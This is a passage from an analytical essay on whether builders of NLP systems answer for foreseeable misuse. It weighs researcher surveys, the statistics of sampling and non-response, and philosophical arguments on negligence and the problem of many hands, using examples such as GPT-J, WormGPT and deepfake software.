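| Developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience | 17% agreed, 59% disagreed | 41% agreed, 31% disagreed |
| Governments should regulate such AI immediately | 41% agreed, 40% disagreed | 66% agreed |
| Governments should never regulate such AI | 78% disagreed | 70% disagreed |

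The first statement comes closest to a duty to prevent harm, and more than two thirds of the researchers accepted it. Dreksler and colleagues caution that it did not specify the risks or who might be harmed. Because the survey was about AI with feelings, some respondents may have been thinking of harm to the AI systems themselves rather than misuse such as fraud or propaganda.

The researchers surveyed in 2024 disagreed mostly about when governments should regulate AI systems with subjective experience. They split almost evenly on regulating immediately, with 41% in favour, but nearly four in five rejected the idea that governments should never regulate. The Metasurvey also found 41% in favour of government regulation, but the match is a coincidence because the questions were different. Its respondents were considering any regulation of existing NLP systems, while the 2024 respondents were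 considering immediate regulation of systems that most of them thought did not yet exist. Their median estimate of the chance that any AI system then had subjective experience was 1%.

Both groups also agreed that AI systems with subjective experience should be accountable for their own actions. Such a system could be held responsible alongside its builder, deployer and users. Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents to assume they were confident that the system had subjective experience, so the answers don't suggest that respondents would let a builder shift blame to a model such as GPT-J.

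Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 international AI experts directly about responsibility. They ran the survey in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times. In each of three rounds, the experts gave ratings with their reasons, and they could revise their ratings after seeing the other experts' answers. This is meant to remove disagreements that arise from misunderstanding and to let people learn from one another's arguments. The final ratings are therefore opinions after discussion, whereas the Metasurvey recorded people's opinions before they had heard anyone else's.

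The panel considered 24 risks, ranging from false information to environmental harm. It assigned the most responsibility for addressing them to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors such as governments, regulators and standards bodies. It judged users and other affected people to be the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues see a moral hazard in this, because the organisations most able to reduce the risks do not suffer most of the harm.

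The ranking looks like support for the view that builders answer for misuse, but it depends on an unusually broad definition. Saeri and colleagues define responsibility by three things:

1. capability, or who can address a risk;
2. obligation, or who should address it;
3. causal influence, or whose failure to act would allow the harm to happen.

Only obligation corresponds directly to a duty to prevent harm. Capability does not imply such a duty, so OpenAI's high capability could raise its rating even among experts who thought that only criminals were to blame for their crimes. Causal influence is closer to having helped cause the harm, although it concerns what an actor fails to do. The definition does not include blame or legal liability, but Saeri and colleagues hope their results will help regulators design rules on liability and insurance.

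The headline result also covers much more than misuse. One of the 24 risks, weapons and cyberattacks, consists of people deliberately using AI to cause harm. Another, dangerous capabilities, includes misuse along with accidents and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Environmental harm and unemployment may involve no misuser, so it is natural to look to developers and governments instead. The category "users" is also awkward because most users are potential victims, but it includes the customers of WormGPT too. An expert who thought of users in general as vulnerable might have judged those customers very differently.

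The experts estimated a greater than 10% chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks within five years, even if organisations adopted practical safeguards. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. People who expect misuse to cause harm on that scale may assign responsibility according to who can prevent it, and consider blame later.

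The panel consisted of several kinds of AI experts rather than a sample of people who build language systems. The term "general-purpose AI developers" also mainly suggests the companies behind models such as ChatGPT. An expert could rate OpenAI's responsibility very high without expecting much of a doctoral student who publishes a dataset of slang, even though the student is also a builder.

### Whether opinion has changed

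The difference between the 52.5% who accepted responsibility in the international survey of 2015 and the 59% who condemned careless releases in 2022 is not good evidence that opinion changed. Leaving out the people who declined to answer in 2015, as Michael and colleagues did with non-committal answers, raises the earlier figure to 54% and narrows the gap to about five points. Two random samples of these sizes answering an identical question could easily differ by up to roughly nine points by chance. These samples were not random, and condemning a careless release differs from accepting responsibility for what strangers do with the system.

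The ACL committee's survey came closer to repeating the 2015 survey, and Fort helped to run both. The committee kept the question about whether people understood the limits of NLP tools, but replaced "the public" and "the authorities" with "stakeholders", and "possibilities" with "possible unintended harms". It also asked respondents whether they had ever taken a class on research ethics, while the earlier question was about courses they were involved in. The new wording is clearer, but any change in the answers could come from the new questions.

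Dreksler and colleagues make the fairest comparison between researchers and the public in these surveys, because they gave both groups the same statements in the same month. Support for immediate safeguards was 17 points higher among the public, and support for immediate regulation was 25 points higher. These gaps are good evidence that AI researchers and Americans in general differed in 2024, at least about AI with subjective experience. They are a poor guide to the views of NLP researchers, who are only part of the AI research community, and to opinion in other countries.

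In the surveys of NLP researchers that have figures on responsibility or careless releases, a majority takes the stricter side and a substantial minority rejects it. The size of the minority varies with the wording, from about a quarter in the French survey to nearly half in the international one. It is therefore unlikely that either view was ever marginal among the kind of people who answer such surveys, but the figures can't show whether either is becoming more common.

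ChatGPT would be the obvious reason for a change in researchers' opinions, but the surveys are poorly suited to detecting one. The ACL committee, Michael and colleagues, and Kaffee and colleagues had all finished collecting answers by the end of June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Van Miltenburg's 2024 survey came later but covered only text-generation researchers, while the other recent surveys covered AI researchers and experts more broadly. These later surveys also asked different questions from the earlier ones, so their results are not directly comparable.

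ACL's president sent members a short questionnaire on 27 June 2026, to prepare for her presidential address on 6 July. The notice from ACL (2026) describes it only as questions about the ACL community and does not mention misuse or responsibility. To measure a trend, someone would have to ask active ACL authors about the Metasurvey's original statement again, even though it is vague.

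## How far the survey figures can be trusted

The Metasurvey's figure of 59% comes from volunteers who answered one question in the spring of 2022. Applying it to NLP researchers in general assumes that the volunteers resembled those who did not take part, and that their answers to that question show what they think about misuse. Either assumption could be wrong, and the resulting error may be much larger than the margin of error that surveys usually report.

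### Sampling error

Even a perfectly random sample rarely matches the population exactly. For a share p among n people, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41 / 327) ≈ 0.053

The margin of error is about 5 points either way, which gives a range from 54% to 64%. If someone drew many random samples and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true share.

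The calculation uses all 327 respondents, but the 59% is a share of only those who took a side. There were at least 262 of them, so the margin of error is at most 6 points. The lower end of the range is then 53%, still a majority of that group.

The margin-of-error formula works only if every eligible author was equally likely to take part. Michael and colleagues warn that their sample was not uniform and that their results could be strongly biased. Recruiting more people in the same way would have reduced the margin of error but not the biases.

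### The authors who did not answer

The 327 respondents were about 5% of the 6,323 eligible authors. If all the respondents took a side, about 193 agreed that releasing an easily misused system is unethical and 134 disagreed. The share of all eligible authors who agree could then be anywhere from about 3% (193 / 6,323), if all 5,996 nonrespondents disagree, to about 98% (6,189 / 6,323), if they all agree.

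Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey data alone cannot exclude them. Narrowing the range requires an assumption about how people decided whether to take part. If authors who condemn such releases were k times as likely to answer as authors who do not, the true share who condemn them is 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.41k).

| How likely those who condemn such releases were to answer, compared with the rest | True share in the field |
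|---|---|
| Half as likely | 74% |
| Equally likely | 59% |
| 1.44 times as likely | 50% |
| Twice as likely | 42% |

A small difference in willingness to respond would be enough to create the majority. If the field were evenly divided, and 6.1% of the authors who agree and 4.2% of those who disagree filled in the questionnaire, 59% of respondents would agree.

It is unclear whether people who worry about misuse were more likely to respond than people who don't. Those who worry may be more willing to answer questions about ethics, and the incentive, a $10 donation to a charity of the respondent's choice, may also have appealed to them. But only eight of the 32 statements concerned ethics, so the subject probably attracted them less strongly than it did in the 2015 surveys, which were entirely about ethics.

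A higher response rate helps, but can still leave wide uncertainty. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) describes the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, which emailed 1,972 philosophers at 99 leading departments, sent up to two reminders, and received 931 responses, a rate of 47.2%. Without assumptions about the nonrespondents, the share of the whole group holding any given view is uncertain by 53 percentage points. Atheists, for example, made up 72.8% of respondents, but could be anywhere from 34% to 87% of the whole group.

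The list let Bourget and Chalmers compare respondents with non-respondents. The response rate was 48% for men and 37.7% for women, and regional rates ranged from 41.5% in Canada to 55.6% in Australasia. Correcting for these differences changed every main result by less than one point, but the correction cannot rule out a difference in opinion between respondents and otherwise similar philosophers who did not respond. In *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, Bourget and Chalmers call their response rate high enough for reasonable inferences about the group, but accept that some selection bias may remain.

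Michael and colleagues recruited respondents mainly through open advertising. Because they had to look up addresses by hand, they sent personal invitations to only 568 of the eligible authors, each of whom had published at least eight qualifying papers since 2019.

### Skew and reweighting

ACL's statistics are the closest available comparison. The figures for region and students come from its 2021 membership, and those for gender from attendance at its 2017 conference.

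| Group | Metasurvey respondents | ACL |
|---|---|---|
| Living in the United States | 58% | 35% |
| Living in Asia or the Pacific | 8% | 26% |
| Students | 35% | 53% |
| Men | 67% | 70% |
| Women | 25% | 24% |

Michael and colleagues noticed the shortage of Asian respondents while the survey was still open. One of them posted the survey on the Chinese platform WeChat, and they wrote to many of the most-published authors, including many in Asia, but few more people answered. Only 3% of respondents lived in China, compared with 9% of ACL's members.

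The survey sample also leaned towards Twitter users. Twitter was where 37% of respondents heard about the survey, while 21% heard through ACL's email to its members. About three quarters used Twitter to follow or discuss NLP. Researchers who argue about ethics online may have firmer views on misuse, in either direction, than those who don't. The results can't be corrected for this because nobody knows how many eligible authors used Twitter.

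Correcting for gender is easier. Reweighting means counting some groups more heavily, so that the sample has the same make-up as the population. Since 74% of women and 53% of men agreed about misuse, the result for a field in which a share w of researchers are women is:

agreement = 74w + 53(1 − w)

Reweighting the sample to match ACL's actual proportions of men and women gives 58.4%, almost the same as the published figure, because the sample already had roughly the right balance. Weighting men and women equally would give 63.5%, about 4.5 points above the published figure, but the field is not evenly split. Each ten-point increase in the share of women adds about two points.

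Region could matter more because the sample was less representative in that respect. Reducing the American share from 58% to 35% would change the result by 23% of the gap in opinion between Americans and everyone else. Michael and colleagues don't report that gap for the misuse statement, but the statement isn't among their ten strongest demographic correlations. Its correlation with living in the United States was therefore no stronger than about 0.19, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 20 points between two groups of similar size. The correction would then be at most four or five points, in an unknown direction.

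A separate correction for Asia would be much less reliable, because only about 26 respondents lived in Asia or the Pacific. For them to represent 26% of the field, each would have to count for a full percentage point of the result, so if five of them had answered differently, the total would move by five points.

Michael and colleagues decided against reweighting because they had demographic data only on ACL's members, not on active authors, and because some groups were too small. They also doubted that the few Asian residents who answered were typical of researchers in Asia. If they weren't, counting them more heavily could make the result worse. The decision seems right, because the corrections that can be calculated are modest, and the most important one, for differences in willingness to answer, requires information that nobody has.

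### Two readings of one sentence

The phrases "build and publicly release" and "can easily be used in harmful ways" in the misuse statement are open to interpretation, so even if all 6,323 authors had answered, it would be unclear what they had agreed to.

The first phrase combines two acts, and respondents could not say which they objected to. "Publicly release" also covers both a filtered chatbot on a company's website and weights that anyone can download. A researcher who approves of the chatbot but condemns releasing the weights has no obvious answer.

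In the second phrase, "easily" might mean that a criminal needs no skill, that the system has no safeguards, or that it makes a crime easier than existing tools do. "Harmful ways" could include anything from a cruel joke to bank fraud. It could also cover harm without bad intentions, so a patient who follows a chatbot's mistaken medical advice might count, although that is error rather than misuse. The statement also omits benefits, so respondents had to decide for themselves whether the system was useful enough to justify the danger.

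Two researchers could both think that EleutherAI was right to release GPT-J and that the seller of WormGPT was wrong to sell it, yet give opposite answers to the survey. The first takes "easily be used in harmful ways" to cover any program that will write a fraudulent email on request. That includes GPT-J, whose release she approves of, so she disagrees with the statement. The second takes the phrase to mean tools like WormGPT, whose obvious use is crime, so he agrees. A third researcher, who thinks EleutherAI acted wrongly, would also agree and be counted with the second.

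Some of the 59–41 split may therefore be a disagreement about words. Michael and colleagues tried to reduce such problems by asking pilot participants whether any statements were leading or hard to answer, and rewrote some of the statements. But the finished survey had 32 statements, each with a prediction to make, and was meant to take about 20 minutes, which left less than 20 seconds per answer. Michael and colleagues suspect that some people answered an easier question than the one asked, and on misuse the easier question might have been whether harmful AI is bad.

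### Effects of the answer format

Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, a habit called acquiescence. Survey researchers usually check for this by giving half the respondents the opposite statement, in this case that it is acceptable to release an easily misused system. If wording made no difference, 41% would agree with that. If 49% agreed, the share condemning such releases would be 59% under the original wording and 51% under the reversed wording, and the best estimate would be about 55%.

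Michael and colleagues considered using reversed versions of the statements but decided against it because it would have complicated the analysis. They also point out that people who attack an opinion would not always defend its opposite. It is therefore unknown how much of the 59%, if any, is due to acquiescence. Respondents did not agree with everything, since only 17% accepted that larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP. But a habit of agreeing could still have added a few points to every statement.

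The missing midpoint makes opinion look firmer than it is, without favouring either side. If "it depends" had been an option and a fifth of those who took a side had chosen it, half of them from each camp, the result would have been 49% in agreement, 31% against and 20% in between, with no majority for either side.

The PhilPapers Survey shows that experts often use such alternatives when they have them. Philosophers could accept both positions, reject both, choose an intermediate view or call the question too unclear to answer, among other options. On 19 of the 30 questions, more than 20% gave one of these other answers or skipped the question. Non-committal answers in the Metasurvey never exceeded 20%. The comparison is loose because the questions were different and philosophers are trained to object to them. Bourget and Chalmers also found that specialists rejected the choice offered more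 often than other philosophers did (15.4% compared with 12.2%). If NLP is similar, a four-point scale may capture the views of the researchers who have thought hardest about misuse especially poorly.

Respondents may also want to appear ethical. The Metasurvey promised anonymity, which reduces the pressure to impress others but not the wish to think well of oneself. *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (Thomson, Reiter and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed researchers about whether others can repeat an experiment and get the same result, gives some idea of how far NLP researchers' descriptions of themselves can differ from their practice. Of 108 respondents who had tested a system with human judges in the previous five years, 65 reported that they always or frequently did so when they published automatic scores. In a separate review of papers from ACL's conferences, only 21 of the 115 that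 evaluated anything had used human judges.

Exaggeration may not explain the whole gap between 60% and 18%. All 108 respondents had used human judges at some point, and people interested in evaluation were probably more likely to answer the survey. The misuse statement can't be checked in a similar way, because a paper's methods section doesn't record opinions about what is unethical.

Michael and colleagues suggest treating all their results as something between what respondents believe and what they want to signal. A researcher who thinks the field is careless might agree with the misuse statement to push colleagues towards caution, even if she can think of several releases she would defend. Another might disagree because the statement sounds like a slogan used by people he dislikes.

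### Other ways to find out

Scenarios would deal best with the vague wording. Each respondent reads a short description of a release and judges whether it was wrong. The researchers running the survey prepare several versions that differ in one feature, and give them out at random:

| Feature | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone can download the weights | People use the system through the builder's website |
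| Alternatives | Criminals already have an equally good system | No comparable system exists |
| Purpose | The system writes text of any kind | The system writes messages to persuade a particular person |

If 70% condemned the downloadable version and 45% the hosted one, the 25-point difference would measure how much access matters to respondents, without anyone having to interpret "easily". Neither the Metasurvey nor the two surveys of 2015 used this method. It needs many answers, because a survey of 327 people split in half can reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more, though asking each person to judge several scenarios would help. The method doesn't address non-response, because the same kinds of people would still ignore the invitation.

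Indirect questioning is designed for opinions that people are reluctant to admit. In a list experiment, half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "what criminals do with my models is not my problem". No individual reveals an answer to the sensitive statement, but the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with it. If the groups average 2.1 and 2.4, the estimate is 30%.

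Keeping individual answers secret makes the estimate less precise. If the counts typically vary by about one statement from person to person, a list experiment with 327 respondents has a margin of error of about 22 points, four times that of the direct question. It would make sense only if researchers were hiding their views on a large scale, which seems unlikely because 41% openly declined to condemn such releases.

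The best way to find out whether opinion is changing is to ask the same questions again. Thomson and colleagues did this for reproducibility, surveying 149 researchers in 2022 and 149 in 2024 with identical questionnaires. They matched the two samples, each with 125 people from NLP and 24 from other areas of machine learning, and with the same number of students in each group. Belz, Reiter and Thomson, who ran the project, announced on a mailing list that they had enough NLP researchers for the second survey and now wanted only people from other areas. They also encouraged people who had answered in 2022 to take part again.

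Repeating a survey can measure a change in opinion accurately even if the survey is biased, provided the bias stays constant. If the survey overstates agreement by eight points both times, the difference between the two results is still correct. But the Metasurvey depended on Twitter to reach researchers in 2022, and the same advertisement there today might reach a different set of them.

Even with this design, Thomson and colleagues found no significant change in answers to any single question about views or experience. With 149 people in each year, chance could plausibly explain a change of up to about 11 points in a result near 50%. They then had two colleagues who had not co-written the study sort the possible answers by whether they showed activity, good practice or awareness, and combined the results. Activity and awareness had risen significantly, but good practice had not.

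The combined result needs some caution because individual answers did not all move in the same direction. For example, the share who had commented on reproducibility when reviewing papers fell by about ten points, which is hard to reconcile with growing awareness. A repeat of the Metasurvey with 327 respondents could detect a change of about eight points in the 59% figure, but detecting smaller changes would require a larger sample.

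A fourth approach infers researchers' opinions from what they write instead of using questionnaires. Authors who submit to ACL's conferences must complete a checklist on responsible research, and the Aberdeen NLP Research Group (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 answers from a single conference in 2025. The checklist therefore includes authors who find ethics tedious and might ignore a survey. However, the group found contradictory answers in 6% of the checklists and signs that some authors were complying only superficially. Authors fill in such documents to get a paper published, so the documents show what they think reviewers want much more clearly than what they believe themselves.

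### What predictions can reveal about false beliefs

The Metasurvey's meta-questions, in which respondents predicted their colleagues' answers, come from the PhilPapers project. Bourget and Chalmers argue that a field's "received wisdom" probably depends less on what most members believe than on what most members think most others believe. They imagine a philosopher who wants to use the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements whose truth depends on facts. She leaves it out of her article because she thinks most of her colleagues reject it. In their survey, 64.9% accepted the distinction and 27.1% rejected it, so she would have weakened her article unnecessarily.

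The same thing could happen with misuse. A researcher who expected colleagues to laugh at a paragraph on criminal uses might omit it, even though most would have approved. Meta-questions can expose such mistakes because people's predictions of their colleagues' answers can be compared with the actual answers.

Michael and colleagues argue that comparing predictions with answers is meaningful even if the absolute figures are not, since vague wording affects both. This is a good argument about wording but a weaker one about the sample, because respondents were predicting the views of all eligible authors, while the results describe only those who took part. If the true share on misuse is 50%, for example, the average prediction of 57% was seven points too high, and its closeness to the survey result of 59% was a coincidence.

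Large gaps between respondents' predictions and their colleagues' views are more trustworthy than small ones. Respondents expected 47% of their colleagues to think that better data and more accurate models could solve the main ethical problems, but only 25% did. The prediction could be right about the whole field only if people who held that view were less than half as likely to answer the survey as people who did not. The prediction bands cannot explain the gap either, because treating every prediction as the midpoint of a 20-point band could distort the average by at most ten points, and the gap was 22.

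Meta-questions don't help if respondents hide their real views when answering the survey. Suppose many researchers privately see nothing wrong with releasing systems that can be misused, but give the respectable answer and expect their colleagues to do the same. Predictions and answers would then match almost perfectly, as they did on misuse, but both would misrepresent what researchers believe.

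## The view that builders answer for foreseeable misuse

Anyone who condemns the release of an easily misused system has to explain why its builders should answer for a crime that somebody else chose to commit. The usual explanation is that the builders could see the crime coming and could have made it less likely. As a set of premises, the argument runs:

1. Builders can foresee some of the misuse of their systems.
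2. They can reduce it at a reasonable cost, above all before release.
3. The people harmed by the misuse never agreed to bear the risk.
4. Builders therefore have a duty to take reasonable precautions, and they do wrong if they release the system without them.

The conclusion is about a duty to prevent harm, and it does not make the builder as guilty as the criminal.

### Recklessness and negligence

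The philosopher Heather Douglas defended the idea behind this argument in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003). She starts from what we expect of everybody, which is that people answer for the harm they intend and for some of the harm they don't. Someone who knowingly creates an unreasonable risk is reckless, and someone who unknowingly creates one they should have noticed is negligent. Douglas takes both definitions from the philosopher Joel Feinberg.

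Her example is a person who burns the brush off a field in a dry summer. He is negligent if he never thinks about how to control the fire, and reckless if he knows it may spread and doesn't care. Either way, he is responsible for the damage to his neighbours' land. But some risks are justified, such as speeding through a city to get a badly injured person to hospital.

By this standard, a team that never asked whether fraudsters would want its text generator was negligent. A team that discussed fraud and released the generator anyway was reckless only if the risk was unreasonable. A critic who calls EleutherAI's release of GPT-J reckless has to show that the benefits to safety research did not justify the risk.

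Misuse always involves a second person who chooses to do harm, unlike the case of the field, where nobody else's decision comes between the man and the damage. In Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, Douglas discusses experiments that make viruses more contagious or more deadly. She writes that if someone released such a virus on the public, that person would be the most to blame, but the scientists might be to blame as well, especially if the misuse was "easy to foresee". One person's blame does not cancel another's, so a pharmacist who leaves the drug cabinet unlocked is still careless when a thief takes the drugs.

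Some scientists have claimed to be exempt from this responsibility. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1947 that science needs complete freedom, and Douglas takes him to mean that society should excuse scientists from worrying about the consequences of their work. She replies that knowledge does not outweigh everything, since nobody would hand over their children for chemical testing. She also compares scientists with defence lawyers, who need not report a client's past crimes because the justice system gives other people the job of uncovering them, whereas nobody has the equivalent job in research. Society could create that job, but the overseers would need authority over every decision in a project, and scientists would lose their independence. Douglas concludes that scientists who want to keep their independence must think about the consequences themselves.

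This last argument is more convincing for research in progress than for the release of a model. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, the physicist Hans Bethe checked whether the explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, and Douglas doubts that anyone outside the project could have made that check. But releasing a model is a single decision, which an outsider could review without having followed all the earlier research. Bethe was also guarding against an accident that he had the expertise to assess, whereas most NLP researchers understand their own systems but know little about how fraudsters operate.

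### The argument within NLP

Bender, Gebru and colleagues made a version of the argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They warned that extremists could use a language model to fill recruitment forums with posts, so that a newcomer would feel surrounded by people who agreed with him. They wanted researchers to consider such dangers before building anything, because people committed to an idea are less likely to change course. One method they recommended is the pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out what went wrong.

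Bender and colleagues were strictest about systems that imitate people. They called work on such systems a "bright line", where developers need to understand a system's effects well enough to block foreseeable harm. Products that imitate human conversation are now used all over the world, so this requirement would apply to most of the industry.

Kaffee and colleagues write that until there are organised efforts to prevent misuse, "the responsibility lies with the professionals themselves". Douglas similarly argues that somebody has to do the job and nobody else is doing it. This works only if professionals are able to do the job, and most of Kaffee and colleagues' respondents did not feel adequately supported by their institutions. Some teachers are trying to prepare future professionals. Nissim, Patti and Savoldi (2025), in *Practising responsibility*, describe a university course on ethics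 in NLP and count awareness of personal responsibility and of misuse by third parties as a critical part of an NLP education.

### How developers pass responsibility along

Many developers agree that their systems could do harm but think that preventing it is somebody else's job. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. One of them, who worked far from any finished product, compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines whose customer's pipes had ended up as gun barrels. He said, "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." An engineer who built translation demonstrations from existing parts did not take full responsibility for those parts, and thought the client who deployed the service had final responsibility. A technical lead at a virtual-reality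 company with military clients was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers.

Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing how they work. Modularity makes large programs manageable, but it encourages engineers to treat everything outside their own part as beyond their control. Widder and Nafus borrow the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's idea of "located accountability", in which people answer for the relationships they have or could have. The virtual-reality company, for instance, could vet its customers because it knew them. Widder and Nafus don't conclude that every engineer should try to foresee everything.

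The developers of a free program for making deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another's body, had less control over their users. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 people from the project for *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*. The project publicly opposed pornography made without consent. Its leaders had considered a filter to block pornographic images and a watermark to mark videos as fake, but decided against restrictions, partly because anyone could remove them from the code. Some contributors argued that deepfakes would have arrived without their work, or that nobody blames a paint manufacturer for an offensive painting.

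They did have some influence, and they used it to refuse technical help to people making pornography and ban them from the project's forums. One participant thought built-in restrictions would stop many others, because people who want that kind of video "just want the end result" and only very good programmers could remove the restrictions. Yet one leader, who sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports, tried not to look at the details because the reports helped him improve the software. Since he knew about these uses, whether he was reckless in Douglas's terms depends on whether the software's benefits justified the risk.

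Both studies are small, and almost everyone interviewed was a man. They are good evidence of how developers reason about responsibility, but not of how many reason that way.

### Testing the premises

The premise about foresight requires only that builders could anticipate the kind of misuse, not which customer will rob which company. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that executives can be at fault if they should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were probable. A text generator that writes fluent business emails will probably attract people who want to write fraudulent ones. NLP grant applications are full of predicted benefits, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis, warns against accepting that developers can predict a system's benefits accurately but find it impossible to predict its harm.

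Even careful builders will fail to foresee some misuse, and it would be unfair to blame them for that. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which is about programs that hack, describes such blame as backdating responsibility to a time when the builders had neither the knowledge nor the power they needed. But the premise is only that builders can foresee some misuse, and how much they foresee in practice is an empirical question.

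The premise about reasonable burden is more open to dispute, because "reasonable" leaves a lot to judgement and precautions can burden people other than the builder. If EleutherAI had restricted GPT-J to a few approved laboratories, some researchers without large budgets would have lost a model to study. A precaution that criminals can easily evade may not justify even a small burden, so this premise depends heavily on evidence about how well restricted release works.

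The claim that precautions take the least effort before release is easier to defend. The face-swapping project had adopted a licence that lets people use the software for any purpose, and changing it would have required the agreement of many anonymous past contributors. At the start, its leaders could have chosen a different one. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposes licences through which developers forbid certain uses of their work. Such a licence would not deter a determined criminal, but it is very easy to adopt before anybody else has contributed.

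The premise about consent is true of most misuse. Widder and colleagues cite a 2019 study which found that 96% of deepfakes online were pornography made without consent, nearly all of it depicting famous women. Those women had not chosen to use the software or accept its risks. But lack of consent alone doesn't make a risk wrong, since driving is acceptable even though it endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. It does mean that the builder's justification must take the victims into account, and not only what users want.

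### The problem of many hands

A fraud committed with WormGPT involves the people who wrote the training data, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, WormGPT's programmer and his customer. If each contributes a little, perhaps none contributes enough to be responsible. Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. When so many people shape an outcome, it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible.

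AI makes it harder to trace a fault to its source. If a car's brakes fail, an inspector can usually find the faulty part and the company that made it. But according to *AI Supply Chains* (2025), the ingredients of an AI system mix "like a blended soup", and different combinations could produce the same behaviour. Nobody can work out from the finished system how much each contributor added.

Thompson answers by being precise about what people are responsible for. It may be impossible to say who caused AI fraud, but it is fairly easy to find out who decided to release a particular model without testing whether it helped fraudsters, because only a few people make that decision and they usually leave records.

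Thompson also rejects the excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will", which several of the face-swapping developers used. If the excuse worked for one developer, it would work for all of them, and nobody would be responsible for anything that several people were willing to do. He therefore sets aside any other act that would have been enough to produce the harm, and counts an act as a cause if the harm would not then have happened without it. A deepfake program used in a smear campaign counts as a cause even if the culprits could have used a rival program.

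*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* applies the philosopher Luciano Floridi's theory of distributed moral responsibility to developers. Under this theory, everyone causally relevant to an outcome is fully responsible for it, whatever they intended, unless there is a reason to override this. This is a severe default, since for language models it would include everyone whose blog posts ended up in the training data.

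*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) more practically proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The bloggers contributed something but had no knowledge or control. EleutherAI had considerable knowledge and control before it released GPT-J, but almost no control afterwards. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) likewise endorses tracing an action through the chain that produced it and giving each party the share of responsibility it can bear. Neither proposal excuses a party because its share is small.

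### How far the duty extends

Critics can object that a duty to prevent foreseeable misuse has no clear limit. A spelling checker improves fraudulent emails too, and its makers could easily have predicted that. One reply is to make the duty depend on the likelihood and severity of the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* gives a formula that some legal scholars use for negligence, while noting that others dispute it:

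P × L > B

P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. B is often taken to be the burden of preventing the harm, including any benefits lost. Since few precautions work perfectly, it makes more sense to count only the harm that a precaution would prevent. If p is the probability of harm without the precaution and q the probability with it, the builder should take the precaution when:

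(p − q) × L > B

Screening a spelling checker's customers would prevent almost no harm, because fraudsters could use any of a hundred other checkers, and it would inconvenience millions of honest people. Its makers therefore have no duty to screen them. If a model gave serious help with making a biological weapon, the potential harm, L, would be so large that even a small reduction in its probability would justify a burdensome precaution. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) reaches a similar position without the algebra. It argues that greater risks justify stronger constraints, but that too much precaution leaves research constrained by fear.

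The formula also helps with the objection that "easily misused" describes every general-purpose model. That objection is a good one against the Metasurvey's wording, which treats misusable systems as a category, but it is weaker against the argument from foreseeability, which can treat misusability as a matter of degree. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, drew such a distinction in 2019. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) recounts that GitHub quickly removed copies of DeepNude, a program that turned pictures of clothed women into fake nudes, but did not treat a general face-swapping project the same way. DeepNude had hardly any other use, so almost nothing of value was lost by removing it.

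Although builders of general-purpose models cannot examine every possible use, Bender and colleagues argue that builders can examine the likely ones, and that having many applications is no excuse for examining none.

### A tool that imitates a person's writing

Suppose a university group has written a program that reads fifty of a person's emails and produces new ones in the same style. The group wants to learn which features of style readers recognise, and to help other researchers build detectors for forged messages. It would like to publish the program and its weights so that others can check its results.

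The group can foresee the main danger, that a fraudster will imitate a manager and ask an employee to transfer money. The checklist by Kaffee and colleagues would help somewhat, since it asks whether anyone could use the work for surveillance or to manipulate people. It has no separate question about crime because they considered that category too broad. The program also crosses the "bright line" drawn by Bender and colleagues.

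Suppose, with invented figures, that open release would lead to 20 successful frauds averaging €5,000 each, a total loss of €100,000. Giving access only to researchers whose identity the group has checked would prevent €75,000 of that loss. If the checks and the lost research cost €10,000, the group ought to check identities, and releasing the program without doing so would be negligent or reckless.

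The result changes if fraudsters can get nearly the same help elsewhere. General chatbots can already copy a style from a few samples, so perhaps the release would add only one fraud, costing €5,000. The checks would then prevent €3,750 of harm at a cost of €10,000, so the group would have no duty to make them. This argument differs slightly from the excuse that Thompson rejects, because the group would still be among the causes of any fraud committed with its program. The reasoning is still risky, because ten groups could each point to the other nine and release their programs unchecked, even if restraint by all ten would have prevented a lot of harm.

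"Builders answer for foreseeable misuse" could lead to any of three demands on the group:

| Demand | What the group would do | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not build | Abandon the program | The harm outweighs the benefits however the group handles the program |
| Do not release openly | Publish the findings, but give the program only to approved researchers | Open access adds serious harm that selective access would avoid |
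| Release with precautions | Publish a program with safeguards, such as one that imitates only long-dead authors | The safeguards prevent more harm than they cost |

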